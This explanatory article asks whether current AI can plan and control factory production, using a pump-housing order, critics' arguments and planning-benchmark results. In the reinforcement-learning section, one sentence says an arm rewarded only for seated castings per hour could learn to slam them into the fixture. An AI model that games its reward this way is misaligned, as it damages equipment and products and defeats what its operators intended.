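# Can current AI plan and control physical production, or does it mainly recognise patterns?

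## What does planning and controlling physical production involve?

Production planning and control means deciding what a factory, process plant or laboratory will make, in what order and on which equipment, and keeping the machines running as planned while they make it. Computers already do much of this work, mostly by running programs that engineers wrote in advance. Developers now also use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data or practice, and researchers disagree about what the resulting systems can do. Some think these systems only recognise patterns, producing an output because the input resembles earlier examples, without working out what follows from the rules of the situation. Others think they now break problems into steps and plan actions well enough to begin running physical work over long periods.

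Each side's claim depends on which part of the work it refers to, and a single order shows the parts. Suppose a pump manufacturer orders 200 cast-iron pump housings from a machine shop, for delivery in three weeks. The order is invented, but the steps are ordinary. Each housing arrives as a rough casting. A worker or a robot clamps it into a computer numerically controlled (CNC) mill, a machine tool that moves a cutter along a programmed path. The mill faces the flange, bores the chamber where the impeller will turn, and drills the bolt holes. The shop then washes, measures, pressure-tests and packs the housing.

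### The levels of production control

*Reference Architecture for Smart Manufacturing* (Barkmeyer and Wallace, 2016), a functional model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides production into four activities: planning production, managing materials, scheduling jobs and performing them. For the housings, planning sets how many the shop must finish and by what date. Managing materials includes receiving and inspecting the castings and preparing the clamping fixtures. Scheduling splits the order into lots, say four of 50, and gives each a start time. Performing the jobs includes everything from assigning staff to controlling the mill. Barkmeyer and Wallace observed that people still did many of the activities in the model with nothing more specialised than office software.

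ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation, is the usual framework for planning and controlling production. It sorts a manufacturer's activities into five levels. The levels and most of the time frames below follow the summary in *ISA-95* by the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for communication between industrial systems.

| Level | What belongs there | Time frame | In the pump-housing order |
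|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Business planning and logistics | Months, weeks, days | Accept the order, promise a date, buy 200 castings |
| 3 | Manufacturing operations management | Days down to seconds | Split the order into lots, choose mills, track progress |
| 2 | Automation and control systems | Under a second | Run the cutting program and hold the cutter on its path |
| 1 | Sensors and actuators | As Level 2 | Position sensors, axis motors, clamps |
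| 0 | The physical process | Seconds or milliseconds | The cutter removes iron |

"Real time" means something different at each level. At Level 4 it can mean figures that arrive a few hours after a shift ends, and at Level 3 it means a few seconds after an event on the shop floor. The borders between levels are also less firm than they look in the table. The OPC Foundation places supervisory software, which gathers readings from many machines and shows them to an operator, at Level 3, while *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (2025) places it at Level 2.

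### Scheduling over days, sequencing over hours

If each housing needs 24 minutes of machining, the order takes 80 hours on one mill or 40 on two. Somebody has to fit those hours around the shop's work for other customers. Ten jobs waiting for one mill can run in 3,628,800 sequences, and a second mill multiplies the choices. In *Formalizing ISA-95 Level 3 Control with Smart Manufacturing System Models*, McGinnis (2019) describes most scheduling problems of this kind as extremely difficult in theory. Probably no method can guarantee the best schedule without computing time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In practice, shops settle for a good schedule, and conventional optimisation software has helped them find one since long before language models existed.

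Once work begins, the schedule needs constant attention. McGinnis names five kinds of decision that a Level 3 controller makes, and the pump shop faces all of them. Admission is whether the shop takes a rush order for 20 valve bodies this afternoon, and sequencing is whether they go ahead of the third lot of housings. Assignment is which mill gets them. Routing is where a part goes next, for instance whether a housing with an undersized bore returns to the mill. The last kind concerns changes of state, such as when to refit a mill with different tooling. Choosing well among these options requires some prediction of their results. The rush order, for example, may require two hours of refitting and make the housings late. A model that predicts how a situation changes after an action is a world model, whether an engineer wrote it as a simulation or a network learned it.

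The written process for a product normally lists only the steps that make it. It leaves out moving the part, storing it when the next machine is full, and dealing with a failed inspection, though no housing ships without those steps. A controller can generate many of them by rule. But McGinnis expects that there will probably always be unanticipated disruptions that the controller cannot resolve from the task and its prepared extensions alone. A batch of castings with hard spots that break drills would be one. At present, such cases usually go to a person.

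### Supervision over minutes, machine control over milliseconds

An operator or a program monitors each lot while it runs. As the cutter wears, the bores come out slightly smaller from one housing to the next. After a few measurements, the operator or program shifts the tool's programmed position by a hundredth of a millimetre to compensate. Measuring the result of each action and correcting the next one is called feedback control, or closed-loop control. Here, each cycle takes minutes.

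The same principle works much faster inside the mill. The textbook chapter *Design and Analysis of CNC Systems* describes how the CNC computer turns the cutting program into position commands for each axis, sensors measure each axis's position and speed, and the computer corrects the motion at fixed intervals. In an example setting from *The INI File Components*, the manual for the open-source machine controller LinuxCNC, the interval is one millisecond. A cutter advancing 600 millimetres a minute moves a hundredth of a millimetre in that time.

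Industrial drives commonly nest three such loops, according to *Feed drive modelling for the simulation of tool path tracking* (2011). The outermost loop controls position, the middle one velocity, and the innermost one the electric current, which sets the motor's torque. The two inner loops use proportional-integral control. If *e* is the gap between the commanded and the measured value, the correction is

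*K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × (the sum of *e* over time),

where the two constants are settings that an engineer or an automatic procedure tunes. The first term responds to the present error. The second grows for as long as an error persists, and so removes small steady errors that the first would leave in place. In one drive family, Schneider Electric's *Control Loop* gives the current loop a cycle of 62.5 microseconds, or sixteen corrections per millisecond.

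Open-loop control sends a command without measuring the result. A washing station that sprays each housing for four minutes, whether it is clean or dirty, works this way. Stepper motors, which turn by a fixed angle for each electrical pulse, generally do too. If a stepper motor jams and misses a pulse, the controller carries on as though the axis had moved. Machinekit's *Integrator Concepts* contrasts stepper motors with servo motors, which need a position sensor and careful tuning but are faster and more accurate.

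None of this fast control needs a language model, and a system that takes a second to answer would be too slow for it. McGinnis describes control at Levels 0 to 2 as executing predefined operations, and in 2019 judged it reasonably well understood. That judgement applies to manufacturing with known parts in known positions. Picking a casting out of a jumbled bin is also low-level control, but nobody can write down all the movements beforehand. Continuous processes such as distillation also pose harder control problems, and often use model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best moves over a short future window.

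### Plans, policies and long tasks

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For one housing, the plan might be to clamp, face, bore, drill, wash, measure, pressure-test and pack it. The order matters because an unmachined flange would leak in a pressure test. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to its next action. A very simple policy is "if the bore measures undersize, shift the tool". In current robotics, the rule is usually a trained network, which might take a camera image of the castings and output an arm's next movement. A vision-language-action model also takes a written instruction.

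A system can control production without being able to plan it, or the reverse. A robot arm may load castings well using a learned policy that doesn't represent the delivery date or even the next operation, while a program may produce a faultless plan for all 200 housings and have no means of picking one up.

The whole order is a long-horizon task, meaning that it has many dependent steps and an early error can spoil later ones. For example, if a chip of metal under the clamp tilts the casting, the mill bores the chamber at a slight angle, and nobody finds out until the housing reaches the measuring station. With eight steps for each of the 200 housings, the order contains 1,600 step executions. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody repaired the failures, about 15 housings would be lost.

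### How the learning systems are trained

Developers train a language model in stages. They begin with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and give it text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Most current models learn from images as well. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers to instructions, and later by trial and error on tasks that require tools and on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. People disagree about whether models mainly recognise patterns partly because the first stage rewards only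 text prediction, while the later stages reward getting a problem right.

That training by trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and it can also train a policy that uses no language. To train an arm to seat a casting in the mill's fixture, the designers might give a reward of 1 when the casting sits correctly and 0 otherwise. At first the arm moves almost at random. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm makes the actions that preceded a reward more probable. This raises the expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Thousands of failed attempts would wreck a real fixture, so developers often train the policy in simulation. It must then transfer, which means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Training optimises only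 the reward, so rewarding seated castings per hour with no penalty for scratches can produce an arm that slams castings into the fixture.

### Scripted automation and autonomy

The finished pumps stand on steel frames, which a robot arm welds in another factory. The arm makes the same joint thousands of times, quickly and accurately, with nobody near it. An engineer worked out the path, speed and order of the welds, and the arm repeats them without making any decisions. This is scripted automation, in which machines repeat movements programmed in advance.

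The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A draft revision, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines automatic mode much more narrowly, as a mode that allows a robot to execute programmed tasks. Under both editions, one can judge the degree of autonomy by the quality of decision-making and by independence from people. The welding arm is highly independent but makes almost no decisions. Sensors alone do not change this much. An arm that uses a camera to follow a slightly crooked seam has feedback control, but an engineer still chose the seam.

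A factory with few workers therefore does not by itself show that AI can plan. It may only show that engineers planned thoroughly for a product that seldom changes. A better test is who or what works out a new course of action when the part, its position or the order of work differs from what the engineers prepared for.

Machine learning can also help write the program that a factory controller runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, note that once engineers have commissioned a controller, it executes "a largely fixed automation task". They propose that an AI agent write and revise the control program while ordinary deterministic code continues to drive the motors, because they consider direct real-time control by AI too risky. In their demonstration, an agent running on the language model DeepSeek V4 wrote, installed and ran a program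 for a sorting line, then modified it to handle several product types, with no manual help after the prompt. But three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm, so no objects moved, and the prompt described the control logic, so the agent did not have to work it out. The result is therefore evidence that a language model can turn a described procedure into working control code.

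### Four abilities

Demonstrations of AI in production often show one ability and leave readers to assume the rest. Finding a plan means producing a sequence of actions that would work if every step went as intended: an order of operations for the housings, or a schedule that meets the delivery date with the mills available. Researchers can test this entirely on a computer. Executing the plan physically means gripping the casting, seating it and cutting it to size, with real friction and real variation between castings. A system can do this by following a plan that somebody else made.

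Reliability over many steps is usually measured by the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the whole task. This rate means little without the length of the task and the test conditions. A video of one well-made housing is almost no evidence that the two-hundredth will be as good.

Running a whole operation unaided would mean taking the pump order from acceptance to shipment and dealing with the late castings, the broken drill and the customer who changes the quantity halfway through. An assessment should count human help by recording who set up the equipment, who restarted it after a fault, and who decided what to do when the plan no longer fitted.

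## What do critics mean when they call current AI pattern recognition?

Critics who call current AI "pattern recognition" make several different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that language models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for the mathematics of cause and effect, focuses on which questions people can answer with a given kind of data. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, thinks text is the wrong material for learning about the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training examples.

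### Retrieval in place of planning

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it can blend many remembered texts into one that nobody wrote. Kambhampati argues that planning often requires a hard search, and that nothing in the way developers train or run a text predictor would make it search. He also distinguishes knowing about plans from making one. Anyone who has read enough machining manuals knows that shops drill, wash and measure, but an executable plan must also handle clashes between steps, such as two lots that need the same fixture at the same time. Kambhampati found that papers reporting planning by language models often used tasks without such clashes, or left a person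 to resolve them through repeated prompts.

If a model retrieves its plans, unfamiliar wording should lower its score. Kambhampati's group tested this with Blocks World, a toy problem in which a program restacks blocks one at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, its score fell sharply, although the logic of the problems was the same. The new names did not affect classical planners, which are hand-written search programs. If a model planned well on renamed problems without outside help, that would count against the claim that models retrieve their plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, has now largely done this. It loses some accuracy on renamed problems but is still competitive with winners of the International Planning Competition.

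Kambhampati's position has also changed. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that "reasoning models", which write long intermediate text before they answer, perform better on planning problems. They attribute this to a program that checks the model's attempts during training, and say that training gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model's weights. They still consider these models brittle when prompts vary, and recommend using them to propose solutions that a separate verifier checks.

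### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Questions at the first level are only about observation, such as how often drills break when the operator has slowed the feed. Questions at the second level are about intervention, such as how often drills would break if the shop slowed the feed on every casting. Questions at the third level are counterfactual, such as whether a drill that broke at full feed would have survived at a slower one. In general, one can't answer a higher-level question from lower-level data without assumptions about what causes what.

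Suppose the pump shop's log covers 1,000 castings, 200 of them with hard spots. Operators usually slow the feed when they hear a hard spot, but the log doesn't record hardness.

| Casting | Broken drills at slow feed | Broken drills at full feed |
|---|---|---|
| With hard spots | 18 of 180 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Ordinary | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | 18 of 720 (2.5%) |
| All, as logged | 19 of 260 (7.3%) | 24 of 740 (3.2%) |

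Slowing the feed protects the drill in both kinds of casting, yet the logged totals make it look harmful. In Pearl's notation, *P*(broken | slow) is 7.3%, while *P*(broken | do(slow)), the rate if the shop slowed every cut, is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3%.

For full feed, the same calculation gives 8%, but the logged figure is 3.2%. A controller that learned from the totals would speed up the mill and break more drills. A log ten times as long would reduce its statistical uncertainty without correcting the mistake. To get the right answer, the shop must either record hardness and know that it affects both feed and breakage, or run an experiment.

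*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, placed machine learning on the first level. ChatGPT partly changed Pearl's mind. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had overlooked that text can contain causal information. A model can read in a handbook that a slower feed protects drills, without seeing any breakage data. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered a counterfactual question, saying that a prisoner facing two riflemen would have died even if one had held his fire. Pearl still objected that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and so would need prompting from scratch for a question about inoculation with the same structure. In remarks that circulated in February 2026, he maintained that larger models would not overcome the mathematical limits he sees.

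Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because it involves trying actions. He said a chess program can learn which of the moves it has tried leads to checkmate more often, but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried, or about doing two things together. A system would contradict this prediction if it correctly forecast the effect of a new combination of machine settings that no text describes. The argument from observation is also weak against an AI agent that can run its own trials, for example by changing the feed on fifty castings chosen at random and counting the broken drills.

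### Text and the physical world

LeCun argues that language models lack a usable world model. In April 2026 he said that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because almost none can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In October he made the milder claim that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict consequences, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

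One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text a language model is trained on. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about two million optic nerve fibres each carry a byte per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to pretrain a large language model. The comparison is weaker than it looks because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and many current models also train on images.

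LeCun makes a better argument about prediction. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how a model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know it will fall but not in which direction. LeCun therefore wants one network to turn observations into an abstract description that omits unpredictable detail, and another to predict how that description will change. A planner could then search for actions whose predicted result matches the goal. In his view, a pure language model does no such search and only produces the next token.

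Yann LeCun exempts mathematics and code from his criticism because manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning in those fields. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that AI elsewhere replays knowledge people have accumulated. His exception covers more factory work than he seems to intend. Scheduling lots and writing controller programs are largely symbolic, so his argument gives little reason to expect AI to fail at them. The argument does apply to clamping, cutting and other work that depends on how material behaves.

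LeCun also has a commercial interest in this argument, because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative. His broadest claim, reported in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), is that language models are "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video. A single language model that controlled machinery from camera images on an unfamiliar task would refute that claim, but refuting the claim about reliability would require high success rates over many attempts.

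### Cases outside the training data

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that neural networks approximate functions, which is different from learning them. In 1990s experiments that illustrate the difference, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which always end in 0. Given 1111, it typically produced 1110. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 infers the rule "copy every digit". Training adjusted the network's connections to each output digit separately, and those for the last digit had only needed to produce 0. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus calls this property of training "localism" and blames it for the failures of much larger networks on unusual cases. Writing in Communications of the ACM, he connected his argument with Kambhampati's doubts about reasoning models.

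It is hard to say in advance what counts as unusual for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a critic can call any failure "outside the distribution" and any success "inside" it. Kambhampati's later account has the same problem, because almost any success can be described as "compiled". Both accounts can be tested only if someone specifies the new cases before seeing the results.

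Marcus's criticism is hard to apply to the mathematical results of late 2026. OpenAI released many results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that they might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only show clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs. He wanted to know the architecture, the training data and the failure rate. In November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but credited months of guidance from Alpöge, along with Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He expected that library to be of little use in robotics.

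The result counts against the broad idea that these systems can only reproduce what they have seen, because no training set contained a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1859. It is consistent with Marcus's narrower view that progress will be fastest where a program can check the answers. Comparable progress in repairing disrupted production runs, where no such program exists, would count against his view.

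### Tests that could separate recognition from planning

Kambhampati's renaming test is one of several ways to make familiar examples less useful. The others below follow from what the critics claim.

| Change | In the pump shop | Result expected from retrieval | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the symbols | Call the mill "province" and clamping "feast" | A correct plan becomes a wrong one | Ordinary names give a real planner useful hints too |
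| Lengthen the problem | Schedule 40 lots instead of four | Good plans up to a familiar length, then collapse | Small slips add up even when the method is sound |
| Change the rules | A new coating requires the pressure test before the bolt holes | The usual order of operations | The system may have misread the rule |
| Disturb the work | One mill fails halfway through the second lot | The old plan, or a stock repair that doesn't fit | Feedback control alone can absorb a small disturbance |

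Task length is the easiest of these to misread. At the 99% success per step assumed earlier for the pump order, a system would complete 200 steps in only 13% of attempts, whether it plans or not. A much steeper drop would be stronger evidence that it doesn't plan. Disturbance tests can make a system seem to plan when it doesn't, because a controller can push a displaced cutter back onto its path without any information about what the cut is for. A useful disturbance has to make the rest of the plan wrong, so that following it accurately would ruin the order.

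Changing the rules is probably the most direct test of planning, provided the tester confirms that the system understood the new rule. This test is also relevant to Pearl's claim, because the system must work out the effect of an arrangement it has never observed.

### Reinforcement learning and stored search

Defenders of current AI often reply that reinforcement learning isn't imitation, because it rewards answers that work, even ones no person has written down. Kambhampati and colleagues counter that the kind used for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 may be closely related to ordinary training on examples. If so, the examples are the model's own successful attempts, so the model may still be retrieving, but it isn't limited to copying people.

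Another reply is that a trained policy can store the results of a search done during training, by a person or a program, and then produce good solutions immediately. Kambhampati agrees that this happens and compares it to slow deliberation becoming fast habit, but he concludes that it doesn't show the model can plan. A machinist who shifts the tool as soon as a bore measures undersize isn't deliberating either, yet still gets the bore right. The stored policy is a problem when an order falls outside what the earlier search covered, because the system then needs some way to search again.

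### How AlphaZero combines recognition with search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. One identifiable part of the program recognises patterns and another plans.

A neural network takes a game position as input and, in a single pass, gives each legal move a probability *P* of being worth playing. It also estimates the result of the game as a value *v* between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). This is pattern recognition, much like a strong player's first impression.

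The program then looks ahead. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average result found so far after that move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has tried all the moves together, and *c* is a constant. The rules of the game determine the position that follows each move. When the search reaches a position it hasn't examined before, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update *Q* for every move on the way there.

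Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1. After 100 trials, 90 of them through A, the search has found a strong reply to A. A's average is now 0.1, while B's is 0.3. With *c* = 1, A scores about 0.20 and B about 0.39, so the search tries B next, even though the network gave it a lower probability. After several hundred trials, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

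Training feeds the results of search back into recognition. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *P*,

where *z* is the actual result and π is the share of trials that the search gave each move. (The full formula has another term, which keeps the weights small.) The network thus learns to guess at once what the search took hundreds of trials to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. Much of AlphaZero's recognition is therefore stored planning.

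LeCun himself cited this design in his conversation with Manyika, describing language models that generate many candidate answers and a separate network that picks the best. He granted that this is reasoning by search, though he no longer considers such systems pure language models. Pearl's point about untried moves doesn't apply to AlphaZero either, because the rules show where an untried move leads.

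But AlphaZero had exact rules, as many practice games as it needed and a clear winner. Scheduling the pump order is fairly similar, since a program can represent mills, machining times and delivery dates. Gripping an oily casting is much less like a game, and a system would have to learn its world model for that task from experience. According to *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026), AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido proposed a similar combination for factory robots in October 2026, with a world model to predict the results of actions and a fast model to choose movements.

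### Mechanism and capability

AlphaZero's search can be read in its program, but researchers have to infer what happens inside a language model, and they disagree about what counts as evidence. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) considers two explanations of how Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro solve block-stacking problems. The model may use its intermediate text as working memory for a step-by-step search, or it may pick the right path from associations between tokens. The paper favours search, because the text is organised like a search and grows in proportion to the plan's length.

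Kambhampati and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence. They examined models trained on the written-out steps of the A* search algorithm. Many of the step-by-step searches these models wrote broke the algorithm's rules, for instance by removing items from a list that didn't contain them, and some of the faulty searches still ended in the right answer. So intermediate text can look like a search without being a valid one. Researchers would need access to the network's internal activity to settle the matter for Gemini.

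Critics and defenders of current AI often talk past each other because one side is discussing how a system produces an answer (mechanism) and the other whether the answer is good (capability). In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a model's apparent understanding of language doesn't show that it understands as people do. A model can lack human-like understanding and still do the work well. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026, but still treats the nature of the model's "reasoning" as unsettled.

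For production, a system's capability matters more than its mechanism. The current loop in a servo drive works without understanding anything, and customers accept the parts as long as the bores are round. Mechanism still matters indirectly, because a factory can test a system in only a limited number of situations and will later face others. If a model retrieves familiar plans, a good record on ordinary orders is weak evidence that it can cope when hard castings arrive and a mill is down. The record is better evidence if the model works out consequences from the rules.

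How much this criticism matters depends on whether anyone can check the output before acting on it. A program can compare a proposed schedule with the delivery dates and available mill hours before anybody cuts metal, so the shop hardly needs to know how the model found it. It is much harder to check beforehand whether a robot's grip will hold an oddly shaped casting, so the shop has to rely on past trials and some understanding of how the system chooses its movements.

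## Can language models find valid plans when the rules are given?

When given all the rules, the best language models now find valid plans about as often as the best classical planners. In 2023, the best language models failed most stacking puzzles with a handful of blocks. But some recent models still do badly at puzzles that people find easy. The tests below measure only the ability to find a plan. Nothing in them slips or wears out, and a program can check almost every answer.

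### States, actions and goals

Most of these tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation planning researchers have shared since 1998. In its basic form, a *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An *action* has preconditions and two lists of facts, those it adds to the state and those it deletes. The *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

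An action *a* is allowed in state *s* only if *s* contains all its preconditions. It then produces the state

*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is valid if every action is allowed when its turn comes and the last state contains the whole goal. Checking a plan is therefore easy even when finding one is hard. The standard checking program, VAL, goes through the actions in order and reports the first one whose preconditions fail.

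Blocksworld, the formal version of the stacking puzzle mentioned earlier, has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
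| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

### A problem with three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The starting state is

on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(C), clear(B), handempty

and the goal is on(A, B) and on(B, C), a tower with A at the top.

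Achieving one goal fact and then the other doesn't work. If you put A on B first, you have to take A off again to move B. If you put B on C first, B and C are both on top of A. The shortest plan takes C off A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. The last column of the table is for the renamed version explained below.

| Step | Action | Facts deleted | Facts added | After renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
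| 1 | unstack(C, A) | on(C, A), clear(C), handempty | holding(C), clear(A) | x5j(r8, f3) |
| 2 | put-down(C) | holding(C) | ontable(C), clear(C), handempty | c8b(r8) |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | ontable(B), clear(B), handempty | holding(B) | t3y(n6) |
| 4 | stack(B, C) | holding(B), clear(C) | on(B, C), clear(B), handempty | g6l(n6, r8) |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | ontable(A), clear(A), handempty | holding(A) | t3y(f3) |
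| 6 | stack(A, B) | holding(A), clear(B) | on(A, B), clear(A), handempty | g6l(f3, n6) |

The final state is ontable(C), on(B, C), on(A, B), clear(A), handempty, which contains the goal.

Three blocks allow only 22 states, including those in which the hand holds a block, so a program can check them all. Ten blocks can stand on the table in nearly 59 million arrangements. Classical planners avoid examining most of these by estimating how far a state is from the goal. One old method calculates this estimate as if actions only added facts and never deleted any. In the example, B could then be on C after two steps and A on B after three. Adding these gives an estimate of five steps, close to the plan's true length of six. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that this estimate, which involves no learning, ranked small problems in three domains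 by difficulty with an average correlation of 0.93.

### The same problem with random names

Now replace every name with a random string. A, B and C become f3, n6 and r8, "on" becomes k4v, "ontable" h1s, "clear" w9t and "handempty" m2q. The starting state reads

k4v(r8, f3), h1s(f3), h1s(n6), w9t(r8), w9t(n6), m2q

and the goal is k4v(f3, n6) and k4v(n6, r8). The action x5j(r8, f3) requires k4v(r8, f3), w9t(r8) and m2q. All three are in the starting state, so the action is allowed, exactly as unstack(C, A) was. The other five steps carry over in the same way. There are still 22 states, and every solution has the same length as before.

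However, renaming removes a lot of information that would help a human reader. Nothing in "x5j" suggests that these are objects with weight, or that one has to remove the top object before touching the one below. Someone who knows Blocksworld well might still notice two pairs of actions that undo each other, and guess which puzzle this is.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives objects random names but leaves the action names readable, on the grounds that scrambling them would test symbol manipulation instead of planning in natural language. This is reasonable for judging a planning assistant, since real machine shops use familiar names. It is less helpful for testing whether a model retrieves its plans, because a model could use the familiar action names to retrieve them.

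### Early results on PlanBench

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published the test suite PlanBench in 2023. Its Blocksworld prompts state the rules in plain English. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long chains of reasoning go wrong, reproduces one of these prompts, whose rules include that stacking or putting down a block empties the hand. PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, a version with the names changed. GPT-4's low scores on both versions, described earlier, were the main evidence for the retrieval view.

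PlanBench results are now less clear, because newer models' scores differ widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two newer models on four of the benchmark's problem sets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 99% on all four, including Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33% on Mystery Blocksworld, 49% on a delivery problem and 7% on a deceptively renamed version of it.

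The gap is probably less exact than it looks. A smaller language model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on a single PlanBench set varied by up to ten points. They also found faults in another benchmark, which tests planning trips and meetings. Its answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, and OpenAI's models lost marks for counting it only once.

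### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test than PlanBench in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run past 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The researchers later extended the test to a model released in 2026.

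Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. Two others, DecStar and the older LAMA, solved 227 and 204.

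| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
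| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: fetch spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four and trailed it in the other four, solving only half as many Rovers tasks. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did best where a plan repeats the same few actions, as in making sandwiches. A total lead of 11 tasks is also small for a single run. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. The best of the three classical planners in each domain, chosen with hindsight, would together have solved 253 tasks. Overall, Gemini did about as well as a classical planner, which is still remarkable for a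 program that nobody designed to plan.

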